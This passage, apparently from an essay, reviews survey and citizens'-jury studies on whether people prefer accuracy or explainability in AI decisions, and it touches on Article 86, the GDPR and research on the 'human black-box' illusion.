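| 246, representative of the UK | The same uses | Mean of 3.68 |
| 84 in the US | Five uses, with different stakes and scarcity | Explanations mattered more when stakes were high or resources scarce |
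| 261, representative of the US | Systems with 60% to 90% accuracy | Mean of at least 3.72 at every level |
| 112 in the US | Accuracy against explanations | Preference for accuracy |
| 1,344, representative of the US | Accuracy against explanations | Preference for accuracy |

In the first study, people cared similarly about explanations whether the AI system made the decision or only advised a person. This finding fits Article 86 better than the GDPR, because Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

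In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. The average answer slightly favoured accuracy, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied) from the midpoint. High stakes and scarce resources, which had made people value explanations more, also made them more willing to give up explanations for accuracy. In the largest study, though, the effects on this willingness were extremely small.

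Nussberger and colleagues note that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. Participants also weren't told how any decision had turned out. Someone who has just been refused a loan might care more about explanations than someone imagining a system for other people.

People who discuss the question at length seem to distinguish more finely between settings. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who deliberate before giving their views. The juries preferred accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more, partly because explanations help people improve their prospects and make it easier to find and correct bias. An explanation matters more to a rejected applicant, who needs to know what to change or contest, than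 to a patient, who mainly needs the right diagnosis.

None of this measures whether people expect more explanation from machines than from one another. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner argued that people think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones even when both are opaque, partly because they assume that other people decide as they would themselves. That would be a social version of the illusion Rozenblit and Keil found with zips and can openers. It could also help explain why an applicant might accept "three missed payments" as a reason from a loan officer but ask for more when a computer gives the same reason.
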